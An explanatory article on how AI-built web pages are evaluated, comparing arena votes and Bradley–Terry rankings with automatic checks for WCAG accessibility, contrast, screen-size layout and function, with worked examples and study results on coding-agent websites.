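# Automatic checks in the evaluation of AI-built web pages: accessibility, screen sizes, speed, errors and functional tests beside human preference

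## Why judge a web page by both votes and automatic checks?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can build a working web page from a one-line description. Two kinds of evidence are used to find out which model does this best. One is the pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two pages made for the same request is better. The other is the automatic check, a test run by software that gives the same kind of verdict for every page and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

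Suppose someone types "build a recipe planner" and gets a page from each of two models. One page is green, with large food photographs, a rounded card for each day of the week and ingredient lists in light grey on white. The other is plain white and looks like a spreadsheet. The green page's "Shopping list" button does nothing, and on a phone its cards for Saturday and Sunday lie beyond the right edge of the screen. Every button on the white page works, but the recipes vanish when the user reloads.

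Two sensible cooks can disagree about the photographs, but they can find out whether the shopping-list button works by pressing it. The contrast of the grey text can also be checked objectively. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable criteria from the World Wide Web Consortium, specify a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 for text of ordinary size, and light grey on white has roughly half that.

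The vanishing recipes are a harder case because the request never mentioned saving, though most people who plan Tuesday's dinner on Sunday expect the plan to still be there on Tuesday. A script can check whether the recipes disappear, but someone has to decide beforehand that this counts as a failure.

### How an arena collects votes

An arena is a public site where users compare the outputs of two unnamed models and vote. *WebDev Arena* (Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues) describes the best-known one for web pages, which opened in December 2024. A user typed a request, two models each wrote an app, and the user tried both and voted for one, a tie, or "both bad". The site ran the apps because reading their code is a poor substitute for using them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls judging generated code by hand extremely challenging, since the reader has to understand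 long stretches of raw code.

Website designs made up 15.3% of the requests, games 12.1% and clones of existing products 11.6%. Many votes came from the sample requests on the site's front page; a request to clone the code editors VS Code or Cursor came up 4,189 times. Removing duplicates cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking of the models. The median request was 11 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is too short to mention phones, keyboards or slow connections. Users therefore either took for granted or never thought about most of what an automatic check could test.

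Of the votes, 18% were "both bad". Vichare and colleagues traced many of these to plain failures, such as code that imported a nonexistent library or would not compile. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *Text Arena (Coding)*, its description of the same benchmark, that voters still saw the broken apps. Some of these votes therefore recorded failures that an automatic check could have caught before anyone voted.

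Other facts don't show up in the votes at all. Soon after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison described in a blog post, *WebDev Arena*, how he had asked for a tool with "No React", React being a popular JavaScript library for building interfaces. Both models used React anyway, because the site's hidden instructions required every model to use it. A vote for the nicer app would not record this, but a script could detect it from the code almost at once.

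On 12 November 2025, a successor called Code Arena took over the web ranking, according to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) from Arena, the company that runs both. Models in Code Arena work as agents that plan, create files and revise them over several steps, and the site logs each action. Voters still compare two live apps, and Arena says they weigh functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste.

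So a single vote mixes fact with taste, and nobody records how much of each. A voter may pick the white page after pressing the shopping-list button and finding that it doesn't work, which is a small functional test, or may never press the button and vote based on the photographs.

Arena carried over none of the old votes because they came from a different environment and scoring system. This caution seems right, since in the old arena the same model scored 13 to 89 points higher when it could write freely than when it had to return its code in a fixed data format. The scores therefore depended on the set-up as well as the model.

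The requests have changed too. Arena sorted more than 250,000 requests from five months into seven overlapping categories. The most common, at about 29%, is pages based on a known design, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. Several published examples contain requirements that a machine could test. One user wanted a chess game that highlights legal moves and detects checkmate, and another wanted a calculus tool that would "fit everything onto the screen with no scrolling needed".

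### From votes to a ranking

No user compares all the models, and most pairs of models meet only a few times. To get one list out of this, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per model. Each model has a positive strength *s*, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 90 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both results. The formula then gives A a 6/7 chance, about 86%, of beating C, even though no one has compared the two. Real votes are never this consistent, so the software calculates the strengths that make all the observed votes most probable.

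Leaderboards usually print the strengths on the scale of chess ratings, where a rating is R = 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. The same formula then reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If C has a rating of 1000, B comes out at about 1120 and A at about 1311. Only the gaps carry meaning.

Arena (2026) had counted 391,241 votes on 90 models in the web ranking by 19 June 2026. *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a survey of the site by the Iranian agency Mehr News, put the total above 603,000 by 21 August. The scores below are for 23–29 November 2026 and come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its "front-end development" table appears to be Code Arena's web ranking. The last column applies the formula to the scores and ignores ties.

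| Rank | Model (effort setting) | Score | Votes | Expected share of votes for the leader against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1822 ± 15 | 2,159 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1820 ± 11 | 5,121 | 50% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xHigh) | 1773 ± 9 | 6,973 | 57% |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1769 ± 15 | 2,091 | 58% |
| 6 | GPT 6 Astra (Max) | 1764 ± 8 | 9,541 | 58% |
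| 9 | Qwen4 Max (xHigh) | 1752 ± 16 | 1,794 | 60% |
| 30 | Mimo V2.6 Flash | 1637 ± 7 | 10,215 | 74% |

The top models' scores are close, and early scores change as more votes come in. Two weeks before, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* for 9–15 November listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 1838 ± 21 on 1,215 votes, 23 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. It described the lead as clear, although the two intervals overlapped. After fewer than a thousand further votes, the lead had shrunk to 2 points. Even the model in thirtieth place would win about one vote in four against the leader.

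Statisticians can correct some faults in the votes. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one new type of comparison favoured whichever model was shown on the left, and it added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for this in its text, vision, search and document rankings. This kind of correction works for a bias that someone has noticed and that is detectable in the vote log, but it can't show how a voter would have judged the page after opening it on a phone.

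The scores are also relative, a limit that no correction removes. If every model on the list began to write its text in unreadable grey, the ranking could stay the same.

Votes are slow to collect, so benchmark makers often replace voters with a judge model, which is a language model asked to score or compare outputs. How well these judges agree with people varies. Developers also train reward models to predict people's preferences, then use the scores to train other models. Those models may never learn to get right what the original voters overlooked.

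### What a browser does with a page, and how a script can operate one

A web page reaches the browser as text in three languages. HTML lists what the page contains, such as a heading, a table or a button. CSS sets how those things look. JavaScript, a programming language, controls what happens when the user does something.

The browser turns the HTML into a tree of objects in memory, called the Document Object Model (DOM). In the recipe planner, the page contains a table with a row for Tuesday, and that row contains a cell with the words "Lentil soup". The browser then applies the CSS, works out the size and position of every element for the current window, and paints the result. JavaScript can change the tree at any time. When the user adds a recipe, a few lines of code insert a new cell, and the browser paints again.

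Two pages can look identical and still have different DOM trees. A model can make the "Add recipe" button from HTML's button element, or from a plain box with a coloured background and some JavaScript that reacts to clicks. People using a mouse can't tell the difference. But unless the model adds more code, the Tab key skips the box, and a screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people, doesn't announce it as a button. A program that inspects the DOM can find this directly.

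Tools such as Playwright and Selenium let a script operate a real browser, usually without a visible window. The script can open the planner, set the window to the width of a phone, find the field labelled "Recipe name", type "Lentil soup", click "Add" and look in the DOM for the new cell. It can repeat these steps on every page from every model, and the result isn't affected by fatigue or by how attractive the photographs are.

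### Five families of check

Accessibility audits check the DOM and styles for violations of WCAG-based rules, such as the pale ingredient text or an unlabeled field. Layout checks open the page at several viewport sizes (the viewport is the area of the screen where the page appears, measured in CSS pixels) and look for content that overlaps or runs off the edge, like the missing weekend on the green page.

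Speed tests measure how long a page takes to appear and respond. Lighthouse, Google's open-source tool, combines such timings into a performance score from 0 to 100 and also scores accessibility and best practices. Error checks collect console errors, the messages a browser logs when something goes wrong while loading or running the page. End-to-end tests operate the finished page as a user would and check the outcome. For example, a test of a meal-planning page might put lentil soup on Tuesday, press "Shopping list" and check whether lentils appear.

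Each automatic check supplies partial ground truth, meaning a reliable verdict on one property of a page but not on its overall quality. How reliable the verdict is depends on the rule. In its separate ranking of general-purpose agents, Arena used simple rules to detect when a model's command had failed. It replaced them with a judge model in October 2026 because they flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. A rule does much better at checking whether text has a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, because contrast ratio is already a number.

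A blank page with one black heading passes the contrast rule, fits every screen, loads at once and logs no errors, so only the end-to-end test would reject it. A weekly planner can pass all five families of checks and still be so dreary that nobody would keep using it, because no check covers dreariness. Voters notice both problems immediately, but they miss faults they can't see or don't test for. A voter with good eyesight, a mouse and a large monitor can miss poor contrast, broken keyboard controls and a layout that doesn't fit a phone.

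It makes sense to use both votes and automatic checks, and Arena has started to do so outside web pages. Mehr News reports that in 2026 Arena added a factuality measure to its text and search rankings, which extracts checkable claims from an answer and verifies them. For web pages, however, combining votes and checks into a single score could let the easiest checks to run decide the ranking. A person needs a few minutes to try two recipe planners properly, whereas software can test the contrast on thousands of pages overnight, so a benchmark with a limited budget gathers many contrast results and few careful votes. Votes among the leading models are already close to even, so a modest difference on one easy check could be enough to reorder them. Developers who tuned their models to climb that ranking would run into Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it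 their target.

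## How much of accessibility can an automated audit find?

Software can precisely measure the contrast of the recipe planner's grey ingredient text, but it can't tell whether the description attached to a photograph of lentil soup is accurate. WCAG requires readable contrast and accurate descriptions, so a page can pass every automated accessibility check and still break the guidelines. The share of problems that tools catch depends a good deal on how one counts, and published estimates range from about a seventh to more than half.

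### What WCAG requires

*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) summarises the four principles behind WCAG. Content must be perceivable, so an image needs a text alternative for people who can't see it. It must be operable in different ways, such as by keyboard or voice. It must also be understandable, and robust enough to work with current and future technologies.

Each principle contains guidelines, and each guideline contains testable success criteria. The numbering follows this order, so criterion 1.4.3, on contrast, is the third criterion of the fourth guideline of the first principle.

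Every criterion is at level A (the minimum), AA or AAA (the strictest). A page that conforms at AA meets all the A and AA criteria, 55 in the current version. Some subjects appear at more than one level. For ordinary text, criterion 1.4.3 (AA) requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, and criterion 1.4.6 (AAA) requires at least 7 to 1.

The current version is WCAG 2.2, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in October 2023 and updated in December 2024. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the October 2023 text is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 40500:2025, and W3C expects the updated text to become one by late 2026. The European standard that most organisations use for the EU's accessibility law still relies on WCAG 2.1. Any page that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1, but a page can pass an audit against 2.1 and fail one against 2.2.

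W3C (2026) published a new Working Draft of WCAG 3 on 10 September and expects several more years of work on it. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026*, written before that draft, gave 2028 as the earliest date for the final standard. According to its *WCAG 3 Introduction*, W3C will not retire WCAG 2 until several years after WCAG 3 is final.

The draft replaces the three levels with core requirements, supplemental requirements and assertions. A site conforms if it meets all the core requirements, and the supplemental ones go further. Assertions are documented statements about how an organisation works, such as that it tested its captions with people who need them. An audit of the finished page can't verify that kind of assertion, so software alone won't be able to assess everything in the new standard.

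### How a rule engine tests a page

A rule engine is a program that applies a fixed list of tests to a page. The best-known one for accessibility is axe-core, an open-source engine from Deque Systems. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) opened each page in a browser controlled by Playwright, inserted the axe-core script and called its main function, which checks the page against the rules and returns the elements that break them.

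One rule, under criterion 4.1.2 (Name, Role, Value), requires every button to have discernible text. Suppose the recipe planner has a delete button that shows only a picture of a bin. Sighted users recognise the picture, but a screen reader may announce only "button". To catch this, an engine collects the buttons in the DOM, skips those hidden from everybody, and works out each remaining button's accessible name, which is the text a screen reader would announce. The name can come from words on the button, a label or an attribute from ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of attributes that tell assistive software what an element is and what it does. The button fails only if the name is empty.

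For unclear cases, engines have a third verdict, which axe-core calls "needs review". Suh and Malek (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, describe two engines that draw finer distinctions. IBM's Equal Access Accessibility Checker separates violations from potential violations, which it can't confirm, and from matters that need a person's judgement. QualWeb, another open-source engine, sorts elements into passed, failed, warning and inapplicable.

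Suh and Malek counted only the definite violations and failures. This sensibly avoids penalising a page for problems it may not have, but it also makes a page full of undecided cases look as good as a clean one. A benchmark that reports only failures should at least publish the number of undecided cases next to them.

Some of axe-core's rules don't come from WCAG. On the pages that Oyelayo and colleagues tested, its most frequent result was content outside the landmarks, the marked regions that let screen-reader users jump around a page. This affected 3,794 elements, compared with 875 that had poor contrast and 716 images without alternative text. But the landmark rule is a practice recommended by Deque, axe-core's developer, and not a WCAG success criterion. Adding up all of axe-core's results therefore mixes advice with violations, and on these pages the advice would dominate the total.

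### The contrast rule, worked through

Colour contrast is one of the accessibility requirements best suited to automated checking. The rule compares the relative luminance of two colours, meaning their brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Screens mix each colour from red, green and blue, and a page specifies the amount of each as a whole number from 0 to 255. These numbers don't rise in proportion to the light, so the first step is to convert them. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula. Divide the number by 255 to get c, and then take

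c / 12.92, if c is at most 0.04045

((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if c is larger

With R, G and B as the three converted values, the luminance is

L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B

Green has by far the largest weight because it contributes most to how bright a colour looks. The contrast ratio is then

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ belongs to the lighter colour and L₂ to the darker. The 0.05 allows for the stray light that reaches the viewer from any screen. The ratio runs from 1, for two identical colours, to 21, for black on white.

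In the grey that web designers write as #777777, each pair of digits is a base-16 number equal to 119. Dividing 119 by 255 gives c = 0.4667, which converts to 0.1845. Since all three values are the same and the weights add up to 1, the luminance is also 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1, so the contrast of this grey against white is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48. The grey one step darker, #767676, has a luminance of 0.1812 and a contrast of 4.54 against white.

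| Text colour on white | Luminance | Contrast ratio | Ordinary text at level AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, #000000 | 0 | 21.00 | pass |
| Pure blue, #0000FF | 0.0722 | 8.59 | pass |
| Grey, #767676 | 0.1812 | 4.54 | pass |
| Grey, #777777 | 0.1845 | 4.48 | fail |
| Pure green, #00FF00 | 0.7152 | 1.37 | fail |

The lighter grey fails even though 4.48 rounds to 4.5. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* rules out rounding and gives 4.499 as an example of a failing ratio.

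The contrast threshold of 4.5 to 1 allows for readers with reduced vision. Older standards recommended 3 to 1 for people with ordinary vision. Studies of eyesight found that people with 20/40 vision, which is typical at around age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5, and 3 × 1.5 is 4.5. The AAA threshold of 7 follows from the same reasoning for 20/80 vision. The threshold is therefore a reasonable convention for a population of readers. A page at 4.48 fails, although hardly anyone could tell its grey from the one at 4.54 and it isn't noticeably harder to read. A benchmark that records only pass or fail gives it the same result as a page at 1.37.

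Some of the rule's exceptions are harder to automate than the formula. Large text, meaning at least 24 CSS pixels or about 18.5 if bold, needs only 3 to 1, and an engine can read the size and weight from the styles. Logos, pure decoration and inactive controls have no contrast requirement. A disabled button is usually marked as such in the DOM, but whether faint text is decoration depends on its purpose.

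Text over a photograph is also hard to check because the background has many colours. A caption can be legible over a dark tablecloth and disappear where it crosses a white plate. An engine that reads colours from the styles can't determine whether the contrast is sufficient, so the correct result is "needs review".

Passing doesn't guarantee legibility either. W3C warns that a very thin font can appear much fainter than its specified colour because browsers smooth the edges of letters, but the official test still uses the specified colour. W3C also applies the criterion to placeholder text in forms and to text that appears only when the pointer is over something, so an audit that just loads the page and measures what is visible will miss some of the text it should check.

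### Alternative text: present or correct?

Alternative text is the written description that a screen reader announces in place of an image, and criterion 1.1.1 requires it for images that carry content. An engine can check that the text exists as reliably as it can find an unnamed button, but it is less reliable at judging whether the text fits the image.

Fathallah and colleagues give the example of a test page about vitamins, where a photograph has the alternative text "image". The rule engine accepts this because the attribute isn't empty, although a blind visitor learns nothing from it. The corrected text is "Woman reading vitamin box label while standing in a pharmacy aisle". On the recipe planner, the photograph of lentil soup could have the alternative text "chocolate cake" and still pass.

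One classification divides accessibility violations into three groups. Syntactic violations are missing or malformed code, such as an image with no alternative text. Layout violations are visual or structural barriers, such as poor contrast. Semantic violations are elements that exist but convey the wrong meaning, and rule engines miss these. For images, the draft of WCAG 3 separates the first and third groups. One core requirement is that an alternative is available, and another is that it serves an equivalent purpose.

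An automated audit can also catch some errors of meaning, if everything it needs to compare is on the page as text. On one AI-built course website, the button with the site's name on it showed the words "EpochHistory, in context", but its accessible name was "Go to course catalog". If someone using voice control says the words they see on the button, the command may not work. Software can test for this under WCAG criterion 2.5.3 (Label in Name) by checking whether the visible words occur in the accessible name. It can't check the description of a picture of soup this way, because what the picture shows isn't on the page as text.

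A language model can judge how well a description fits its image, and Fathallah and colleagues use language models to find semantic violations. This may well be useful, but it replaces an automatic check with a model's judgment, which needs to be tested against human judgments, as with any other judge model.

Aljedaani and Mollik (2026), in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, note that earlier reviews consistently found automated accessibility tools poor at problems that depend on context, meaning or the user's experience. Examples include unclear error messages, link texts that don't make sense, and forms where the Tab key moves through the fields in a confusing order. An engine can confirm that the planner shows a message when someone enters a negative number of servings, but not that the message helps them.

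### What share of the problems do tools find?

Audit coverage is the share of real accessibility problems that an automated tool detects, but the term is used for three measures with different denominators. Suppose the recipe planner has 60 pieces of pale text, two photographs with the wrong description and one baffling error message. A tool that catches only the pale text, but all of it, has found 60 of 63 problem instances, or 95%. It has also found one of three types of problem, or 33%. The third measure is how many of WCAG's criteria the tool has any rule for, regardless of what is on the page.

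Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013) reported these measures separately when they tested six tools against WCAG 2.0. The tools had tests for at most half of the success criteria. They found between 14% and 38% of the actual violations, and some of the tools that found more also raised more false alarms.

In 2017, the UK Government Digital Service built a single page with more than 140 deliberate accessibility barriers and ran a range of tools on it. The best tool found roughly four in ten of the barriers, and nearly three in ten were missed by every tool. The test counts rare failures as much as common ones, so it is good for finding gaps in the tools. It is a poor guide to how much they would find on ordinary websites, where the same few failures recur.

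Deque's 2021 study counted these repetitions. It compared automated results with full audits of real sites, which together contained nearly 300,000 issues, and found that automated tests detected 57% of them. Deque makes axe-core and so has an interest in a high figure. Still, most of the gap between this figure and the older results could come from the different denominator. Poor contrast is the most common failure on real sites and one of the easiest to detect, so counting every instance raises the percentage detected.

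Oyelayo and colleagues more recently reported a recall of 0.93 for axe-core, but this is the share of faulty pages it flagged, not the share of violations it found. They used 331 pages with known violations and 331 corrected versions, and checked only whether axe-core flagged anything on each page. A page with ten problems therefore counted as detected if axe-core flagged one of them.

Precision, however, was only 0.51, and together the two figures imply that axe-core also flagged about nine in ten of the "corrected" pages. Either nearly all of these flags were false alarms, or many of the pages weren't fully repaired. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for many of them, and Oyelayo and colleagues acknowledge that violations may remain. The results are therefore weak evidence for either high or low coverage.

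A benchmark maker therefore can't assume that one of these percentages holds for AI-built pages. If models start choosing better colour schemes but keep writing useless image descriptions, the same tool will find a smaller share of the problems, because the ones it detects will be rarer while the ones it misses remain.

### How Lighthouse turns audits into a score

Lighthouse bases its accessibility score on a selection of axe-core's rules. The whole page passes or fails each audit, and each audit has a weight that reflects how seriously a failure affects users. The score is the weighted share of audits passed. It excludes audits that don't apply to the page and items that Lighthouse lists for a person to check by hand.

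Suppose four audits apply to the recipe planner, with weights of 10, 10, 7 and 3, and it fails only the contrast audit, which has a weight of 7. It scores 23 out of 30, or 77 out of 100. If 400 captions were too pale, a developer could fix 399 of them without raising the score. Fewer audits apply to a page with fewer kinds of content, so leaving out the photographs removes the risk of failing the audit on alternative text.

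The bigger problem is that a page can get a perfect Lighthouse accessibility score and still be unusable. In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović deliberately built a page that scored 100 but shut out people who used a keyboard, a mouse or a screen reader. Nobody would expect a model to produce such a page by accident, but it shows that a perfect score means only that none of the audits found a failure.

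### Ninety sites built by coding agents

The most detailed evidence on AI-built sites comes from *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026). Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and inspecting little or none of the code. The researchers had coding agents build 90 complete websites, 30 for each of three projects: a course catalogue, a travel journal with charts, and a meal planner with recipes, a weekly calendar and a shopping list.

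They used three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) at several levels of reasoning effort. The prompts described features and left the implementation to the agent. Each project came with data files so that the agents wouldn't have to invent recipes or travel expenses.

Many audits check only the page as it first loads. On a meal planner, this misses most of the product, because the recipe form may not exist in the DOM until someone presses "Add recipe". Huq and colleagues therefore had another agent write a journey (a Playwright script) for every site, with steps such as creating a recipe, adding it to the calendar and ticking off the shopping list. The script saved the state of the page at checkpoints, and axe-core, IBM's checker and QualWeb tested each saved state. The researchers merged the three reports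 element by element, so that a button flagged by two tools counted once.

Their accessibility score combines two shares:

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

Violation prevalence (VP) is the share of interface elements with a detected violation. Criterion breadth (CB) is the number of different criteria violated, divided by the number that the tools cover. Without CB, one bad colour repeated everywhere would determine the whole score. Unlike Lighthouse's score, this one improves when a developer fixes only some of the pale captions.

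None of the 90 sites was free of violations. The average site had 80.43 faulty elements, violated 3.61 criteria and scored 88.33. A site can score 88 even though 14% of its elements are faulty and it violates a tenth of the criteria covered, and the actual averages are close to these figures. Dense, repetitive forms give a model many chances to repeat a mistake, and the meal planners did worst, with 144.53 faulty elements on average and 425 on the worst site.

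The tools found violations of 13 criteria in all. These were the most widespread:

| Criterion | What typically went wrong | Sites affected (of 90) | Faulty elements per affected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | Pale secondary text, tabs and buttons | 90 | 62.71 |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | Buttons and form fields without a usable name | 58 | 14.86 |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | Structure visible on screen but missing from the code | 37 | 5.43 |
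| 2.5.3 Label in Name | Accessible name doesn't contain the visible words | 36 | 8.69 |
| 3.1.1 Language of Page | No language declared | 29 | 1.00 |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | Scrolling areas that a keyboard can't reach | 22 | 1.32 |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | Charts and graphics without a text alternative | 21 | 7.00 |

Contrast failed on every site and accounted for 78% of the faulty elements. Huq and colleagues suspect that many of these failures come from a single decision, because the same grey appeared in the planner, the recipe cards and the shopping list. If so, changing one colour value could remove dozens of violations at once. A missing label on the recipe form matters more, because it can stop a blind user from adding a recipe at all, and it may be harder for a program to fix properly. A raw count ranks it below the contrast failures because it is only one violation.

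Language declarations were missing from 29 of the 30 course sites and none of the other 60, which suggests a problem in that project's set-up rather than a general weakness of the models. With only three projects, readers can easily mistake a quirk like this for a finding about AI.

Huq and colleagues ran functional tests along the same journeys, and 80 of the 90 sites passed every one. They report that functional correctness was not associated with accessibility, but they give no statistic for it. Because so many sites had perfect functional scores, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. All 80 of those sites had accessibility violations, so passing the functional tests did not guarantee accessibility.

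The choice of model affected the accessibility score, but the choice of agent made no detectable difference. When each model ran in all three agents at high effort, sites by Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85 and sites by GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77, with the other two models in between. Scores also varied by chance. Across three attempts with the same agent, model and settings, the best and worst scores differed by 6.60 points on average. That is most of the 8.08-point gap between the top and bottom models, so a benchmark that builds one page per model and request would need many requests to rank models reliably on accessibility.

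The agents' records help to explain the results. About half of an average agent's actions were checks on its own work, yet not one of the 90 runs included a check specific to accessibility. The models weren't ignorant of the subject. Of the 81 runs with readable summaries of the model's reasoning, 39 mentioned it at least once. (In a second experiment, written accessibility instructions raised the scores but broke some functions.)

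### Code written by people and by models

These results do not show that models are worse at accessibility than people. Fathallah and colleagues cite a 2025 WebAIM survey in which 94.8% of the top million web pages failed to meet the guidelines. When a single violation counts as failure, nearly every page fails, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The first studies of chatbots also found many faults. In one that Suh and Malek describe, 88 web developers built sites by prompting ChatGPT, and 84% of the sites had accessibility problems. The study did not compare ChatGPT's code with code written by people.

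In 2025, Suh and Malek compared the accessibility of human-written and AI-written web code. They took ten established open-source websites, including those of Django, Node.js and PostgreSQL, and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder summarise the interface code block by block. Fresh copies of the same models then rewrote each block from its summary, without seeing the original code or any mention of accessibility. IBM's checker and QualWeb tested both versions against WCAG 2.1. The models' code was often more accessible than the human code, especially in contrast and alternative text, but it was weaker in ARIA attributes.

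The newer study found contrast failures on all 90 sites, but its tasks were very different. The older models rewrote small blocks of pages that people had already designed, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the layout stayed the same. They had first tried whole files, but only about 15% of those could be rendered, against 93% with blocks. The agents in the newer study chose every colour themselves and built many more elements, any one of which could fail.

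The measures differ too. Suh and Malek compared rates of violation, while "90 out of 90" counts sites with at least one failure. A model could beat human developers on the first measure and still fail on every site by the second. The 2025 result is best treated as historical, because it covers two old models and a way of working that coding agents have replaced. Nobody has yet given human developers the same three projects and audited their sites along the same journeys, so we can't tell from the 90 sites whether people or models do better.

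### Three blind testers

Huq and colleagues also asked three blind people, recruited through a mailing list for visually impaired professionals, to try some of the sites. Each did the same tasks, such as creating a recipe, and described any problems. The table compares their reports with the audit results for the three sites that agents built without accessibility instructions.

| Site | Problems reported by each tester | Elements flagged by the tools | Criteria violated |
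|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 4, 2, 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Meal planner | 10, 7, 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Travel journal | 2, 2, 3 | 25 | 2 |

The tools flagged the most elements on the travel journal, where the testers reported the fewest problems. One likely reason is that most of the elements flagged across the study were flagged for contrast, which doesn't matter to someone who listens to the page. Another is that the tools count every element, so fifteen identical unlabelled buttons in a weekly calendar add fifteen to the total, though a tester would probably report them as one problem.

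The number of criteria a page violated didn't match how difficult the testers found it either. The meal planner violated only two, half as many as the course catalogue, but gave all three testers the most trouble. It also had the longest form and the most controls, so a barrier there interfered with more of the task.

These comparisons don't measure audit coverage, because the published counts don't show which reported problems correspond to elements the audit flagged. There were also only three testers, and on the meal planner one reported twice as many problems as another. But every tester ran into at least two problems on every site, even though the researchers had picked the sites from the highest-scoring quarter of each project.

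## Can a script tell whether a page works on every screen size?

On the green recipe planner, the cards for Saturday and Sunday lie beyond the right edge of a phone screen. A script can find this fault by comparing the content's width with the viewport's. But some common layout faults leave those two widths equal, and software often can't tell whether an odd arrangement is a mistake or a design choice.

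### How one page fits many screens

Responsive design means building a single page that rearranges itself to suit the width of the viewport. *Automated Layout Failure Detection for Responsive Web Pages without an Explicit Oracle* (Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2017) describes its main techniques. Fluid grids are columns that stretch and shrink with the window, and flexible media are images that do the same. Media queries switch CSS rules on or off. For example, rules marked "max-width: 767px" apply only in viewports up to 767 pixels wide. A width at which the layout changes in this way is called a breakpoint. The planner might stack its seven cards in viewports up to 767 pixels wide and show them side by side in wider ones.

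These are CSS pixels, which on a phone are larger than the physical dots. An iPhone 12 Pro has 1,170 dots across its screen, but its viewport is 390 CSS pixels wide.

Phone browsers lay out a page as if the viewport were about 980 pixels wide and then shrink the result to fit, unless the HTML contains a viewport tag telling them to use the real width. This default dates from when most pages suited only desktops. Desktop browsers ignore the tag, so narrowing a desktop window to 390 pixels doesn't show what a phone will do with a page that lacks it. Playwright can emulate a phone more fully, including its touch input and how it handles the tag.

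For each screen width, the script opens the page, waits for the layout to settle, gets the position and size of every element from the browser, and usually saves a screenshot.

### One point per pixel

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoderBench*, a benchmark with 24 metrics, use about the simplest test possible. Their script emulates an iPhone 12 Pro and reads two numbers from the root of the page: the full width of the content, including anything off-screen, and the width of the visible area. The difference is the horizontal overflow, and

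score = max(0, 100 − overflow in pixels)

Suppose the white planner shows the week as a table 430 pixels wide, with one column for meal names and seven for the days. In a 390-pixel viewport, it overflows by 40 pixels and scores 60. The user has to scroll sideways to read Sunday.

Now suppose the model puts the table in a 390-pixel box with the CSS rule "overflow: hidden", which cuts off whatever doesn't fit. The page no longer overflows, so it scores 100. But if the columns are equal, Sunday's is about 54 pixels wide, and readers can't see or scroll to 40 of those pixels. With "overflow: auto", the page would also score 100, but the box would have its own scrollbar, so Sunday would still be readable.

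| Version of the planner | Content width | Viewport width | Score | Can the user read Sunday? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table sticks out of the page | 430 | 390 | 60 | Yes, by dragging the page |
| Box clips the table | 390 | 390 | 100 | No |
| Box has its own scrollbar | 390 | 390 | 100 | Yes, by scrolling the table |
| No viewport tag | 980 | 980 | 100 | Yes, after zooming in |

A proper repair, a fault worse than the original, and a page in tiny print thus all get full marks. The metric also stops counting at 100 pixels, so a page 900 pixels too wide scores the same as one 100 pixels too wide. The script measures soon after the browser has built the DOM, so it may miss a large photograph that loads later and widens the page.

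This metric may also favour simple pages, because they contain less that could overflow. That would help explain why GPT-4o, which came last of the 14 systems overall, had the third-best average on it, while GPT-5 High, which came first overall, had the worst. Liu and colleagues don't explain this result.

### The reflow criterion

WCAG covers narrow viewports in criterion 1.4.10 (Reflow), at level AA. Content that scrolls vertically must work at a width of 320 CSS pixels without losing information or functions and without requiring sideways scrolling. A desktop window 1,280 pixels wide has this effective width at 400% zoom, so the criterion helps people with low vision who enlarge the page as well as people with small phones.

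It is stricter than the iPhone test about width, since a card with a fixed width of 350 pixels fits at 390 but not at 320. But it exempts parts that need a two-dimensional layout, such as maps and data tables, so the planner's table may have its own scrollbar as long as the rest of the page fits. The clipped table fails because information is lost.

A script can easily test for sideways scrolling at a width of 320 pixels. To test for lost information, it has to compare the narrow and wide versions of the page, and a person still has to decide whether any missing content matters.

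### Comparing a page with itself

A layout test needs a standard for how the page should look, but most live sites, and nearly all pages that a model builds from a short request, don't have one. Walsh and colleagues instead compare the page with itself at neighbouring widths. An overlap between two elements is probably intentional if it appears at every width, but probably a mistake if it appears at 400 pixels and not at 401.

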